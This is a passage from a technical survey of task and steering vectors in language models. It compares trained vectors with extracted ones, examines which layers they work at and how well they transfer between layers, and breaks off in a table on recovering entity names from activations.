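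For example, an invented model has two-number activations (a, b) and two possible answers. Its later layers give "small" a score of 2b and "huge" a score of a. The query "big" produces the activation (1, 0), so the scores are 0 and 1, the probability of "small" is 27%, and the loss is 1.31. The gradient is (0.73, −1.46). If θ starts at zero and η is 0.5, one update changes θ to (−0.37, 0.73). Adding θ to the activation gives (0.63, 0.73), which raises the probability of "small" to 70% and lowers the loss to 0.36.

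A θ that simply favoured "small" would do badly if the next query were "hot", so θ, like a function vector, has to trigger a computation in the later layers that works for any word. The gradient comes entirely from the layers after the injection layer, so training fits θ to those layers and does not optimise it to work when injected at any other layer.

Each activation in Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 numbers, so θ has 4,096 trainable parameters, about one for every two million weights in the model. When Yang and colleagues use several layers or positions, they train a separate vector for each combination of layer and position. Five positions at one layer therefore require five vectors, or 20,480 parameters.

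Training is short. For antonyms, they used 240 words with their opposites to train θ and another 160 to decide when to stop. Each round of training drew 100 random examples, and there were at most ten rounds. If accuracy on the 160 held-out words failed to improve for two rounds in a row, training ended, and they kept the best vector up to then. (They used AdamW, a common refinement of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each entry of θ, with a learning rate of 0.001.)

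*Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* trains models to form better task vectors, rather than training a vector directly. It trains small transformers from scratch on artificial problems such as linear regression, finds that the task vectors they form are noisy, and introduces a training algorithm that encourages clearer ones. Because this algorithm changes the model's weights, it doesn't help someone who wants a vector for an existing model.

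### Accuracy at the middle layer

Three of the seven datasets are simple word tasks: naming a country's capital, capitalising a word's first letter and giving an antonym. In the other four, the model classifies text. It decides whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative in SST-2, what type of answer a question calls for in TREC, and whether one sentence follows from another in SNLI and RTE.

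The table shows Llama 3.1 8B's average accuracy over the seven datasets, with all vectors at layer 16. The patched activations come from Hendel and colleagues' method, with eight examples in the prompt.

| Prompt and position of the vector | Patched activation | Function vector | Trained vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot, last token | 37.80% | 37.30% | 83.49% |
| Zero-shot, fourth token | 2.16% | 2.68% | 78.39% |
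| Zero-shot, last five tokens | 19.18% | 6.05% | 82.44% |
| Eight examples, last token | 56.12% | 74.78% | 84.61% |

(The published tables disagree about the row for five tokens. One of them gives the trained vector 86.43% there, but another assigns that figure to injection at every fourth layer, so 82.44% is more likely to be right. On this reading, the function vector's accuracy at every fourth layer is 31.88%, and the 6.05% belongs to the five tokens.)

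With eight examples and no vector, the model scored slightly below 80%, a little worse than with the trained vector on a zero-shot prompt. Adding a trained vector to a prompt with examples helped further, but adding either extracted vector made the model worse.

Yang and colleagues trained a new vector for each of the table's four rows, and five vectors for the row with five tokens. The table therefore shows that the training method works in all four settings, but not that any single vector does.

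The fourth token is also an awkward place to test extraction, because a token's activation depends only on that token and the ones before it. If the fourth token is counted from the start of the prompt with examples, it comes before nearly all of the examples, so its activation can hardly contain the task. A trained vector doesn't have this problem, because attention heads in later layers can carry its effect from the fourth token to the last. But its accuracy can still depend heavily on position. In Alibaba's Qwen2.5 32B, it fell from 75.59% at the last token to 36.04% at the fourth.

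In four other Llama models, with 3 to 13 billion parameters, trained vectors at the last token of the middle layer reached 76–83%, and extracted ones 20–52%. Three larger models give a less flattering comparison with few-shot prompts, which are prompts that contain a few worked examples:

| Model | Zero-shot, no vector | Eight examples, no vector | Zero-shot, trained vector | Eight examples, trained vector |
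|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 2.51% | 81.93% | 78.18% | 88.40% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 12.52% | 85.44% | 75.59% | 87.08% |
| Yi 34B | 14.82% | 81.33% | 81.37% | 89.69% |

Trained vectors beat extracted vectors by a wide margin wherever Yang and colleagues compared the two at the middle layer, but they did not always beat few-shot prompting. In Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 32B, the trained vector did worse than prompting with eight examples, by almost 10 points for Qwen. These vectors were also at the middle layer, and another layer might have worked better.

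### What the training data contributes

Training adjusts the numbers in the vector so that the model gets more answers right, so it needs queries labelled with the correct answers. Patching and the function vector recipe don't adjust the vector this way. Patching uses labelled answers only in the examples in its prompts and in any search for the best layer. The function vector recipe also uses them to rank the attention heads.

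The comparison between trained vectors and few-shot prompts is somewhat uneven. For antonyms, a prompt shows the model eight labelled words, while training the vector uses 400, including those used to decide when to stop. Even the smallest dataset, capitals, supplied 97 countries for these purposes. Some of the trained vector's advantage may therefore come from having more data. A vector trained on only eight examples would be a more informative comparison.

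The labels can be preferences instead of facts. Yang and colleagues also trained vectors on questions that offer a small reward now or a larger one later, such as one donut now or two in an hour, with the impatient choice as the target. The answers were free text, and a language model rated how well they expressed that choice from 0 to 10. The trained vector at the middle layer got higher ratings than the extracted vectors and few-shot prompts did. So the method can also work for answers longer than one word, though someone still has to write down the desired answer.

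Training a task vector by gradient descent can be faster than some methods of extracting one. On SST-2 in Llama 2 7B, Yang and colleagues compared their learned vector with State Vector and I2CL, which use optimisation to refine what they extract from few-shot activations. Training and testing took 58 seconds for the learned vector, 66 for I2CL and 91 for State Vector. The learned vector was also more accurate than both when injected at any single layer, although the other two methods normally inject at several layers or all of them.

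### Comparison with LoRA and prefix tuning

Once a vector is trained on labelled answers, its natural competitors are other cheap ways of adapting a model. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) leaves a weight matrix W in place and adds the product of two thin trainable matrices, B and A:

W → W + BA

If W has d rows and d columns, the smallest possible LoRA has one column in B and one row in A, or 2d parameters. Prefix tuning instead trains vectors that act like extra tokens in front of the prompt. Yang and colleagues compared all three methods on SST-2 at layer 0:

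| Method | Trainable parameters | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Learned task vector | d | 92.89% |
| LoRA | 2d | 91.63% |
| Prefix tuning | d | 85.67% |

The task vector scored highest, with half as many parameters as LoRA. But its lead over LoRA was only 11 of SST-2's 872 validation sentences, which could easily be chance. Its lead over prefix tuning was 63 sentences, which is harder to attribute to chance. The LoRA had 2d parameters, the minimum for a square matrix, and in practice people usually use many more. The result shows that a single vector can compete with very small adapters on an easy two-way classification, but not that it could replace LoRA at its usual size.

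Like a task vector, the smallest LoRA adds a fixed direction, B, but it multiplies B by a number, Ax, that depends on the input x. This difference might matter more on a task that the model can't yet do. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026) compares steering vectors with LoRAs of the same size, though in models that generate images and video. In reproducing the gains from reinforcement learning, LoRA showed no detectable advantage in three models and did worse in a fourth. It did better when supervised training taught a model to draw a subject that it couldn't draw before. For six fictional people, steering vectors recovered 68–83% of what full LoRAs had gained in likeness, and a LoRA the same size as the vectors recovered more.

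Something similar may hold for language models. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025) trained vectors on maths by reinforcement learning. Where a vector fell short of full fine-tuning, LoRA usually closed the gap. The paper's working assumption is that a vector can amplify features a model already has but can't create new ones. If so, SST-2 is a favourable test for a task vector, because an 8-billion-parameter model can already tell praise from complaint, and the vector mostly has to specify which labels to use.

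### Does a trained vector explain in-context learning?

Yang and colleagues count it as an advantage that their vector is "unconstrained by" the quality of the model's representations. This freedom is an advantage for accuracy, but a problem when they use trained vectors to study how models learn from examples. When Hendel and colleagues patch an activation, they reuse something the model computed from examples, so a success shows that the activation carried the task. Gradient descent searches all 4,096 dimensions for any vector that raises the probability of the right answer. The resulting vector shows what the model can be made to do, but the model may never compute anything like it when it reads examples.

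Some results support this worry. A vector that beats eight examples must be doing something the examples don't do. Training also produces different vectors for the same task. When Yang and colleagues trained five vectors for each task, vectors for the same task resembled each other more than those for different tasks, but in Llama 3.1 8B the resemblance was only moderate. If several rather different vectors all work, they can't all be the one the model uses.

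*Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* offers a conjecture that would sharpen the contrast. It proposes that the task vector a model forms for itself is a linear combination of the examples in the prompt, roughly

v = λ₁e₁ + λ₂e₂ + … + λₙeₙ

where eᵢ represents the i-th example and the λs are weights. If each example contributes one vector, eight examples can produce only vectors in an eight-dimensional slice of the space. A trained θ is under no such restriction, and could lie almost entirely outside the slice.

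A trained vector pushes the model through states that resemble those of a few-shot run. On SST-2, Yang and colleagues applied the unembedding matrix to the activations of intermediate layers to see what the model would answer if it stopped there. They measured how often this answer was right, how far the right label's score exceeded the wrong one's, and how closely the activations pointed towards the two labels. Trained vectors at layers 8 and 24 moved the zero-shot activations towards the few-shot pattern on these measures.

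That isn't very strong evidence, because all three measures concern the answer, and training rewards θ for producing the right answer. Any vector that worked would have to improve them by the last layer. More interestingly, when Yang and colleagues trained a separate vector for each injection layer, how soon the vectors took effect changed between layers 18 and 20. Vectors injected before this point affected the measures only after several more layers, while vectors injected later affected them immediately. In few-shot runs, the activations begin to turn towards the labels at the same depth, and the training objective doesn't reward this match.

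Still, the match could come from the later layers, which may turn towards an answer at that depth regardless of what triggered them. It would then be evidence that trained vectors and examples use the same later computation, but not that the vectors themselves are alike. A more direct test would remove θ's direction from the activations of a few-shot run. If the model could no longer do the task, but still performed well after a random direction was removed instead, then the examples would also be acting through θ's direction.

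## Which layer works best, and how much does the choice matter?

The comparisons of trained and extracted vectors so far were mostly made at a model's middle layer. To find out whether another layer would do better, researchers run a sweep. For every layer l of the model, they

1. make a vector vₗ from the activations at layer l, or train one there,
2. inject vₗ at layer l, and nowhere else, in runs on zero-shot prompts, and
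3. record how well the model does the task.

A model with 32 layers gives 32 vectors and 32 scores. Because the vector changes along with the injection layer, a sweep doesn't show what one fixed vector would do at different layers. (Function vectors are an exception. Their recipe gives one sum of head outputs per task, so a "sweep" moves the same vector from layer to layer.)

Extracted vectors usually score best at the early-middle or middle layers and poorly at late ones. A simple explanation is that the layers up to l must infer the task from the examples, and the layers after l must apply it to the query. The activation of the last arrow contains little about the task at a very early layer, while hardly any layers remain to apply the task after a very late one.

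Patching has a further problem at late layers. The saved activation comes from a prompt with a dummy query, such as "Plum →", and by the last layer it encodes the answer to that query. The unembedding matrix computes the output from this activation alone, so a model patched after its last layer gives the colour of a plum whatever the real query is.

### A sweep over 1,000 tasks

Most sweeps cover at most a few dozen word tasks. In *One Task Vector is not Enough*, Tikhonov, Oseledets and Tutubalina (2025) built QuiteAFew, a collection of 3,096 tasks. They started from Alpaca, a public set of instructions with model-written answers, and had a language model discard instructions that allow fewer than 30 different inputs or have no checkable answer. Language models then wrote at least 30 input-output pairs for each remaining instruction. The tasks range from classifying a topic to rewriting a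 sentence with a hyperbole.

Tikhonov and colleagues extracted vectors from prompts with seven examples and patched them into Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers. Many of these tasks have no single right answer, so a language model gave each output two scores from 0 to 10, one for format and one for correctness.

The sweep covered 1,000 randomly chosen tasks. The average correctness mark was highest at layer 15, about halfway through the model, but even there it was below 3 out of 10. The best and worst layers differed by little more than a point. The choice of task mattered far more. At layer 15, the vector made the model answer "Sports" to "World Cup football results"; without a vector, it had produced "A list of the". But when the task was to label the parts of speech in a sentence, the model just repeated the sentence, although it could label them when the prompt included examples.

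How much the layer mattered also depended on the kind of task. Scores for instructions that begin with "convert", "classify" or "analyze" rose markedly around layer 15, while scores for those that begin with "edit" or "describe" were about the same at every layer. For the second group, it is more likely that the vector contributed nothing at any layer than that it worked equally well at all of them, because scores were low in every category. Xiong and colleagues, who mixed the vectors of two tasks, also found that the best layer differs from task to task.

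Layer 15 is the best single choice for a large mixture of tasks in one model, though not necessarily for any particular task. Tikhonov and colleagues used it for all of their remaining experiments.

### Do complex tasks need several vectors?

Tikhonov and colleagues suspect that vectors fail on some tasks because these tasks consist of several subtasks, each with a vector of its own. They tested this on an artificial task, turning the description of a car into a short structured record:

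{"color":"red","city":"Sydney","model":"Cullinan"}

The conventional method patches one activation at the arrow before the record begins. Their alternative patches a different activation at each step, taken from the corresponding token in the last example's record. To predict the colour of the new car, for instance, they patch in the activation from the punctuation just before the example car's colour. All of this happens at layer 15. The table shows the average probability of the right token over 100 pairs of prompts and test descriptions:

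| Token to predict | No vector | One vector at the arrow | A separate vector for each token |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word "color" | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.81 |
| The car's colour | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.61 |
| The word "city" | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.74 |
| The car's city | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.93 |
| The word "model" | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.42 |
| The car's model | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.83 |

The single vector had almost no effect. The separate vectors helped everywhere, but the rows for "color", "city" and "model" are weak evidence for subtask vectors. Every record contains these words in the same places, so the patched activation may just carry the next word. The rows for the car's own details are more convincing. If the example car is green and the new car is red, an activation that only carried the next word would produce "green". To produce "red", the model has to look up the colour in the new description, and the patched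 activation evidently makes it do so.

This is one artificial task in one model, so it doesn't establish that complex tasks in general need several vectors. It also doesn't address whether one vector could serve all layers, because the separate vectors differ in token position and all work at the same layer.

### How much the best layer varies between models

The peak in the middle of Llama 3 8B would be more useful if other models peaked there too. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tested function vectors on 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, and patched task vectors on 29 of them. They used familiar tasks: antonyms, past tenses, capitals, and translation between English and other European languages.

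For each model and task, they tried every layer. With function vectors, they also varied the number of attention heads in the sum, from 2 to 1,024, and the strength, from 0.5 to 64. They then divided the best accuracy by the model's accuracy with five examples in the prompt. The table shows how many combinations of model and task reached a given fraction of that accuracy:

| Method | At least 50% | At least 75% | At least 90% | 100% |
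|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vector, default settings | 47% | 37% | 20% | 12% |
| Function vector, full search | 76% | 68% | 52% | 28% |
| Patched task vector | 69% | 54% | 35% | 16% |

In almost a third of cases, a patched task vector reached less than half of the five-example accuracy, even at its best layer. Hendel and colleagues had found that patching keeps about 80–90% of the accuracy on average, but they tested only seven models.

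Even these figures are somewhat inflated. With eight head counts, eight strengths and 32 layers, a full search covers about 2,000 settings, and Da Silva and colleagues report the best of them on a test set of only 50 words. Some of those settings will have scored best partly by chance. Choosing the settings on one set of words and testing them on another would probably give lower numbers.

The best layer varied widely between models and between tasks, so a layer that works for one model may not work for another. For patched vectors, accuracy was often high at the best layer but low on average across all layers. This means a vector that works at one layer can fail at another. In some models no layer worked, so the choice of layer can't have been the problem.

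Da Silva and colleagues looked for features of the models that would predict these failures and found few. Size helped with patching, and all seven models with at least 13 billion parameters did reasonably well. Chat or instruction training tended to improve the results for function vectors and worsen those for patched vectors. The number of heads that a function vector needs varied widely. For capitals, two heads were nearly enough in GPT-J, but in Mistral 7B v0.3 the vector had no real effect until it included 128 of the model's 1,024 heads, and it kept improving up to 512. With the default number of heads, a sweep over Mistral's layers would have suggested that no layer works, because the vector included too few heads.

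### Trained vectors at late layers

A layer may score low in a sweep because the remaining layers can't use any vector injected there, or because they could use one, but not the one they were given. Tests with extracted vectors can't distinguish between these causes. Several studies using such vectors found that accuracy collapses beyond a certain depth, which suggested, but could not establish, a critical depth after which a model can no longer use a task vector.

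If gradient descent finds a vector that works at layer 28, the layers after 28 are able to use one, though failing to find one wouldn't prove that they can't. Yang and colleagues therefore trained a new vector for each layer of Llama 3.1 8B, injected it at the last token of zero-shot prompts, and averaged the accuracy over their seven datasets. The trained vectors beat both patched activations and function vectors at every layer, and the gap was especially wide at late layers. Accuracy fell with depth, but the trained vectors still worked to some extent at layers where the extracted ones had largely failed. Yang and colleagues conclude that their results challenge the idea of a critical depth.

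The trained vectors also did well at early layers, where they matched or surpassed prompts with eight examples. This fits the explanation above for the peak at middle layers. An extracted vector can carry the task only after the model has inferred it from the examples. The task information in a trained vector comes from the training data, so the vector can work at an early layer, and all the remaining layers can help apply the task.

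It is less clear what a trained vector does at a late layer. Consider the extreme case, a vector θ added after the last layer. Ignoring the normalisation that models apply at this point, the scores for all tokens become

W(h + θ) = Wh + Wθ

where W is the unembedding matrix. The term Wθ is the same for every query. The vector can therefore make some words likelier across the board, but it can't trigger any computation that depends on the query.

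For classification, that may be enough. Suppose a model gives "The" a score of 8, "positive" 5 and "negative" 3 after a positive film review, and "The" 8, "positive" 3 and "negative" 5 after a negative one. It outputs "The" both times, although it already scores the correct label above the wrong one. Adding a vector that raises both labels' scores by 4 fixes this, because the correct label then wins each time with 9. This can't work for antonyms, where there is no short list of answers to favour.

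Four of the seven datasets are classification tasks, so they could account for much of the late-layer accuracy, but an average over all seven can't show whether they do. Yang and colleagues also found that on SST-2, multiplying a late trained vector by the unembedding matrix gives words related to the task, as one would expect if the vector favours the labels. The results rule out a depth beyond which no vector has any useful effect, but not a weaker kind of critical depth, after which a vector can still steer the model towards the allowed answers but can no longer make it compute a new one. Separate curves for antonyms and SST-2 would help to settle this.

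### Where small models form the vector

Sweeps on large models show where a vector works but don't explain why it forms there. Small transformers trained from scratch are easier to study because the researcher decides what the tasks are. *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* uses such models, trained on three artificial problems. In linear regression, each prompt lists inputs x with outputs y = w·x, and the task is the hidden list of weights w. The second problem replaces w·x with sin(w·x). In the third, the model must predict (ax + b) mod 1000 for hidden whole numbers a and b.

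The paper patched activations from each layer into a prompt without examples and picked the layer with the lowest error. For linear regression in a three-layer model, this was usually layer 2, with an average squared error of about 0.25, compared with about 1.2 for random guessing. For the sine problem in a six-layer model, it was usually layer 3. For the third problem, it was near the end of the model. (The text names the fifth layer, but a figure caption names the last.)

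One possible reason is that the tasks differ in how much work remains once the model has identified them. In linear regression, after the model has found w, it only has to multiply w by the new input, which one layer may be able to do. The sine problem requires a further step. However, the models also differ in depth, which mattered by itself, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the task. In linear regression models with four or more layers, a single layer no longer stood out, because the information about the task was spread over several layers.

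Training can also change which layer holds a usable task vector, so a transformer has no fixed place for it. The same paper trained eight-layer models with an extra penalty for errors made when the model has only the query and a vector from a designated layer. Patched vectors did hardly better than chance without this penalty, but with it they worked almost as well as examples in the prompt, provided that the designated layer was an intermediate or late one. The method failed at the first layers, presumably because the model hadn't yet processed the examples.

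### What happens to the task at the last layers

Adding one vector for all queries makes sense only if the task's contribution to the activation is roughly the same whatever the query is. Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, tested this in small six-layer models. They split the average activation for task k and current token a into four parts:

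μ + θₖ + νₐ + γₖₐ

Here μ is the overall average, θₖ is the task vector, νₐ depends only on the token, and γₖₐ is the part that depends on the combination of task and token. For each task, the γ terms average to zero over the tokens, so a task vector made by averaging does not include them.

In one experiment, each task was a loaded die, and the model saw a sequence of rolls. In another, each task was a Markov chain, a set of probabilities for which symbol follows which. The table shows how much of the variation between combinations of task and token came from γ:

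| Layer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dice | 0.3% | 0.6% | 1.2% | 1.3% | 0.7% | 0.4% |
| Markov chains | under 0.1% | 0.4% | 1.9% | 12.5% | 42.0% | 51.2% |

The difference makes sense if late layers mainly hold the prediction. The next roll of a die depends only on the die, but the next symbol in a Markov chain depends on both the chain and the current symbol, so an activation that encodes this prediction has to mix the two. Antonyms are like the Markov chains, since the answer depends on both the task and the word. If large models behave the same way, an averaged vector from a late layer would lose much of what the layer holds.

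Yan and colleagues also tested the effect of removing directions from the activations. Their models had seen three tasks very often in training and had to infer unfamiliar ones from the context alone. In the middle layers, these two abilities relied on nearly perpendicular sets of directions. For Markov chains, removing the set that matters for unfamiliar tasks eliminated 99.6% of what the model gained from context on those tasks, but only 2.1% on the three common ones. At the last layer, this separation broke down, and the same kind of removal hurt the common tasks even more than the unfamiliar ones. The task is still present at the last layer, because removing the task vectors' own directions there also does great damage. But it has merged with the prediction, so changing one disturbs the other.

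In large models, the evidence is only observational. Yan and colleagues took 12 pretrained models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters and made task vectors for 12 word tasks at every layer. They then measured how well a combination of these vectors could reproduce the activation h from a new prompt:

R² = 1 − |h − ĥ|² / |h − h̄|²

where ĥ is the best such approximation and h̄ is the average activation over all prompts. A value of 1 means that the task vectors account for everything that distinguishes this activation from the average. R² rose through the early layers, peaked at 0.51–0.70 between 41% and 71% of the way through the model, and then declined. The peak for Llama 3 8B was at layer 13, close to the layer 15 that Tikhonov and colleagues found by patching, even though the tasks and methods were different. In Qwen2.5 7B it was at layer 20 of 28.

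Some of what a prompt conveys appears in earlier layers. When Yan and colleagues filled prompts with statements by a certain kind of person, such as someone interested in science, personas were most clearly separated at layer 6 in the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B and at layer 1 in the chat version of Qwen2.5 7B. Their explanation is that the order of the statements doesn't matter, so a single attention layer can pool them into a summary.

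## Does a vector made at one layer work at another?

Unlike a sweep, a test of transfer keeps one vector fixed and changes only the injection layer. It also needs a baseline, which is a vector made at the injection layer itself. If a vector from layer 13 does badly at layer 25, a vector made at layer 25 might do just as badly there, and the poor result would then be due to the layer rather than the transfer.

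Most tests of a vector at a different layer are side experiments in papers about something else, and several report only a curve or a few sample texts. The results suggest that a vector often still works at a layer earlier than the one it was made at, but loses most of its effect at a much later one.

### From the first layers to the middle

Turner and colleagues took vectors made at one layer of GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, and added them at later layers. They tested this with the vector for "Anger" minus "Calm", which they normally made at layer 20 and added at the same layer with a multiplier of 10. In that normal setup, the model followed the prompt "I think you're" with a stream of insults. Without the vector, it continued with "a little bit out of touch with the reality" and a remark about advertising costs.

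One experiment tested whether such a vector merely acts like an extra word in the prompt. If it does, the first 20 layers contribute nothing to it, and adding the difference between the embeddings of "Anger" and "Calm" at layer 20 should work just as well. The embedding difference did not work as well. The model wrote "a little bit of a liar" and complained mildly about payments, which is hardly angrier than the text without a vector.

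Next, Turner and colleagues recorded the activations just before layer 2, after the first two layers (numbered 0 and 1) had processed the words, and added the difference between them at layer 20. The text became noticeably angrier but varied between samples, from insults to "you're a very nice person". The effect was larger than with the embeddings and smaller than with the layer-20 vector. They conclude that processing in the first two layers accounts for a substantial part of the vector's effect.

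This is weak evidence, because Turner and colleagues judged the anger by reading sample texts and report no counts. The vectors also differed in length. Activations are much shorter at the early layers than at layer 20, they note, with a large jump between layers 0 and 2. The embedding difference may therefore have failed because it was too short rather than because it pointed in the wrong direction. Taking the vector from layer 2 instead changed both its direction and its length. Scaling the embedding difference to the length of the layer-20 vector would have separated the two explanations.

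A vector made at a model's first layer can work when it is added at that same layer. When Turner and colleagues tested their "weddings" vector at different layers of GPT-2 XL, it was already effective at the first, where all the model's layers could still process it.

### From the middle to other layers

Panickssery and colleagues made a vector for each of seven behaviours at layer 13, a middle layer of Llama 2 Chat, then added these vectors at earlier and later layers. The vectors still changed the model's answers, and at some earlier layers the effect was larger than at layer 13. The researchers conclude that the direction is "not layer-specific but rather a general representation of the target behavior."

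However, the effect dropped steeply around layer 17, near the middle of the two Llama 2 models that Panickssery and colleagues studied, which have 32 and 40 layers. They suggest that by this depth the model may already have used the information about the behaviour in further processing, so changing it no longer has the same effect. On their reading, the direction is general only over the first part of the model.

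Some of the drop may have a cause other than the transfer. In the smaller model, vectors applied at the layer where they were made also had the largest effect at layer 13 and the layers next to it, and less effect at later layers. Panickssery and colleagues plot the effects of both the moved vector and each layer's own vector, but they don't compare the two layer by layer.

They also compared vectors made at different layers for one behaviour, a preference for immediate rewards. Similarity fell with the distance between layers, but more slowly in the second half of the model than in the first. Vectors from the late layers are therefore fairly similar to one another, yet a vector from layer 13 has little effect when applied there. This suggests that the model may no longer act on a direction even where it stays stable across the late layers.

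Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on a newer model in *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering*. They studied knowledge conflicts, in which a passage in the prompt contradicts what the model learned in training, for example by claiming that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. They tried to make the model answer from the passage, using steering vectors from sparse autoencoders. These are separate networks that rewrite an activation as a combination of a few directions, called features, from a large set. In this study, each layer's set had about 131,000 features.

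In Gemma 2 9B, a 42-layer model from Google, the most useful feature was at layer 28. Zhang and colleagues report that adding its direction at earlier layers steered the model about as strongly as adding it at layer 28. They also tested the most similar features from neighbouring layers, and both the similarity and the steering effect declined with distance from layer 28. So the autoencoders for more distant layers contained no close copy of the direction, but the direction itself still worked when added at earlier layers. Zhang and colleagues give no accuracy figures for the moved direction and don't report moving it to later layers.

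Todd and colleagues ran the most systematic test. Because a function vector has no single source layer, they could add the same vector at every layer, one layer at a time. They measured zero-shot accuracy on their six main tasks in GPT-J, GPT-NeoX and all three sizes of Llama 2. The vectors worked best at early and middle layers. At late layers, accuracy fell sharply and the vectors had almost no effect.

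This pattern held across tasks and models. The largest models showed the strongest effects at the layers where the vector worked, and also the sharpest drop at later layers. Some vectors never worked very well, such as those for English-to-French translation in GPT-NeoX and Llama 2 70B, but adding them at a middle layer still gave a large improvement over a near-zero baseline. One function vector can therefore serve a range of layers, but that range does not extend to the final layer in any of these models.

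### How much of this is due to length?

All of these tests are open to the objection that activations grow with depth, which makes a fixed vector relatively weaker at later layers. The model rescales the activation to a standard length before each attention block or multilayer perceptron processes it, so these components respond to the vector's size relative to the activation rather than its absolute length.

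In GPT-2 XL, activations grow by about 4.5% per layer on average. Suppose that another model grows at this rate, that its activations have length 100 at layer 13, and that a vector from layer 13 has length 20:

| Injection layer | Length of the activation | Vector's length relative to it | Multiplier that would restore 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 70 | 28% | 0.70 |
| 9 | 84 | 24% | 0.84 |
| 13 | 100 | 20% | 1.00 |
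| 17 | 119 | 17% | 1.19 |
| 21 | 142 | 14% | 1.42 |
| 29 | 202 | 10% | 2.02 |

With the same multiplier at every layer, the vector is almost three times as strong at layer 5 as at layer 29. If it works better at layer 5 than at layer 13, the only reason may be its greater strength there. A larger multiplier at layer 13 might have had the same result.

The growth in length could explain the larger effects that Panickssery and colleagues saw at some earlier layers, but it explains the steep drop near layer 17 less well. In the table, the vector's relative length falls only from 20% to 17% between layers 13 and 17. Llama 2's activations may not grow at the same rate as GPT-2 XL's, but even if they grew 10% per layer, the relative length at layer 17 would still be about 14%. Either the effect depends very sharply on the vector's relative length, or the layers differ in some other way.

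Length also complicates the comparison between a moved vector and a layer's own vector. Panickssery and colleagues gave the vectors for different behaviours equal lengths but deliberately kept the differences in length between layers. A vector made at layer 25 is presumably longer than one made at layer 13, because the activations it comes from are longer. If it works better at layer 25 than the layer 13 vector does, the cause may be its direction or just its length. A fairer test would try several multipliers for both vectors at each injection layer, then compare the best result from each.

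The same question applies to the result in Gemma 2. When Zhang and colleagues steered that model with a single feature, they set the strength to twice the feature's highest recorded activation, or about 121 for the feature at layer 28. They don't say whether they lowered the strength at earlier layers. In their tests, the number of corrected answers first rose with the strength and then fell, so a fixed strength might be too high for an early layer, or it might be closer to the peak there.

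The vectors that Turner and colleagues moved to later layers may instead be too short. If the embedding difference were a fifth as long as the layer-20 difference, multiplying it by 10 would make it only twice as long as the layer-20 difference. That could be too weak to make the text angry, even if the direction were perfect.

### Why moving a vector earlier is easier

Adding a vector at an earlier layer also has an advantage unrelated to the vector's length. Suppose layers 10 to 13 don't respond to a certain vector. Adding it after layer 9 then gives the same result as adding it after layer 13, because the residual stream carries it forward. Its length relative to the activation after layer 13 is also the same in both cases. So if the vector works when added after layer 13, it also works when added after layer 9, even though the four layers in between don't use it.

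Zhang and colleagues think the direction from layer 28 works at earlier layers because it puts the right pattern directly into the residual stream. They estimate that this pattern mainly forms and acts in layers 26 to 29. On this account, a vector added at an earlier layer only has to persist until it reaches those layers.

A vector added too late can't reach the layers that would have responded to it, because they have already run. This difference between adding a vector early and adding it late fits the test results well. Vectors from layers 13 and 28 worked at earlier layers, while the effect of the layer-13 vectors faded at later ones. The embedding difference failed at layer 20, where it had skipped the processing of the first 20 layers.

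If this is right, success at an earlier layer is only weak evidence for a general representation, a phrase that suggests layer 9 uses the same direction as layer 13 for the behaviour. Another result from Panickssery and colleagues casts doubt on this for refusal. They compared the activations of Llama 2 7B Chat when refusing and when complying, along the two directions in which the activations vary most. The two groups separated suddenly at layer 10 and were not clearly apart at layer 9, though they might still have differed there along a less prominent direction. A refusal vector that steers the model from layer 9 may therefore be using a representation that the model itself forms only later.

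To test whether layers 10 to 13 use the vector or only pass it along, one could add it at layer 9 and subtract it at layer 13. The subtraction removes the copy carried in the residual stream and leaves whatever those layers wrote in response to it. If the model's behaviour still changed, the layers must have used the vector; otherwise, it was probably only passing through. The test needs no new training and little more compute than the original experiment.

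Function vectors lose their effect at the last layers, and Todd and colleagues conclude from this that the vectors trigger nonlinear computations in the middle layers. They argue that if a function vector simply shifted the output towards the right word, the residual stream would carry that shift equally well from any layer. They contrast function vectors with the vectors that Merullo and colleagues had studied, which behave more like fixed differences between word embeddings. Those vectors work best at late layers and have little or no effect at early ones.

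Activations get longer in later layers, but that doesn't undermine this argument. A vector added at layer 9 and carried unchanged to the end would be as long in the final activation as the same vector added at the last layer. If it works only when added at layer 9, the layers in between must have processed it. This leaves open whether a stronger vector would have some effect at a late layer.

Scaling up the vector would probably not help the model do the task much better. When Todd and colleagues applied the unembedding matrix to GPT-J's vector for capital cities, the top words were "Moscow", "Bangkok", "Paris", "London" and "Madrid". Adding a larger multiple of the vector after the last layer would only raise the scores of these same cities for every country, without making the model look up the right capital.

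Vectors trained for late layers still work there to some extent, however. A vector moved from another layer can therefore fail at a late layer even when a different vector would work. A shared vector would need to have the effects of both, and tests so far have not found one that does.

### Reading a name from its activation

Morand and colleagues vary only the layer from which they take a name's activation. Their task vector always enters at the bottom of the model. They ask whether the model can recover the whole name from that one activation.

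The names come from CoNLL-2003, a standard collection of news texts with labels for people, places and organisations. For the Pythia models, one of the two families in the study, the median name has three tokens, and 87% of names have at least two. Below, zₗ is the activation of a name's last token after layer l, and θₗ is the task vector trained for that layer. An answer counts as correct only if it matches the original name exactly.

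Morand and colleagues trained θₗ the same way as a learned task vector, with the name as the right answer. They made 15 passes over about 22,000 training examples and tested the result on about 11,000 others. The technique is also called prompt tuning because the vector replaces a written instruction.

There are two versions of the test. In the first, the model gets only zₗ and θₗ, so it has to produce the name from the activation and from what it learned in training. In the second, it also gets the sentence in which the name occurred. It can then copy the name, although it still has to find out where the name begins and ends. Phi-2 did best of the models that Morand and colleagues tried:

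| What Phi-2 had to produce | Without the sentence | With the sentence |
|---|---|---|
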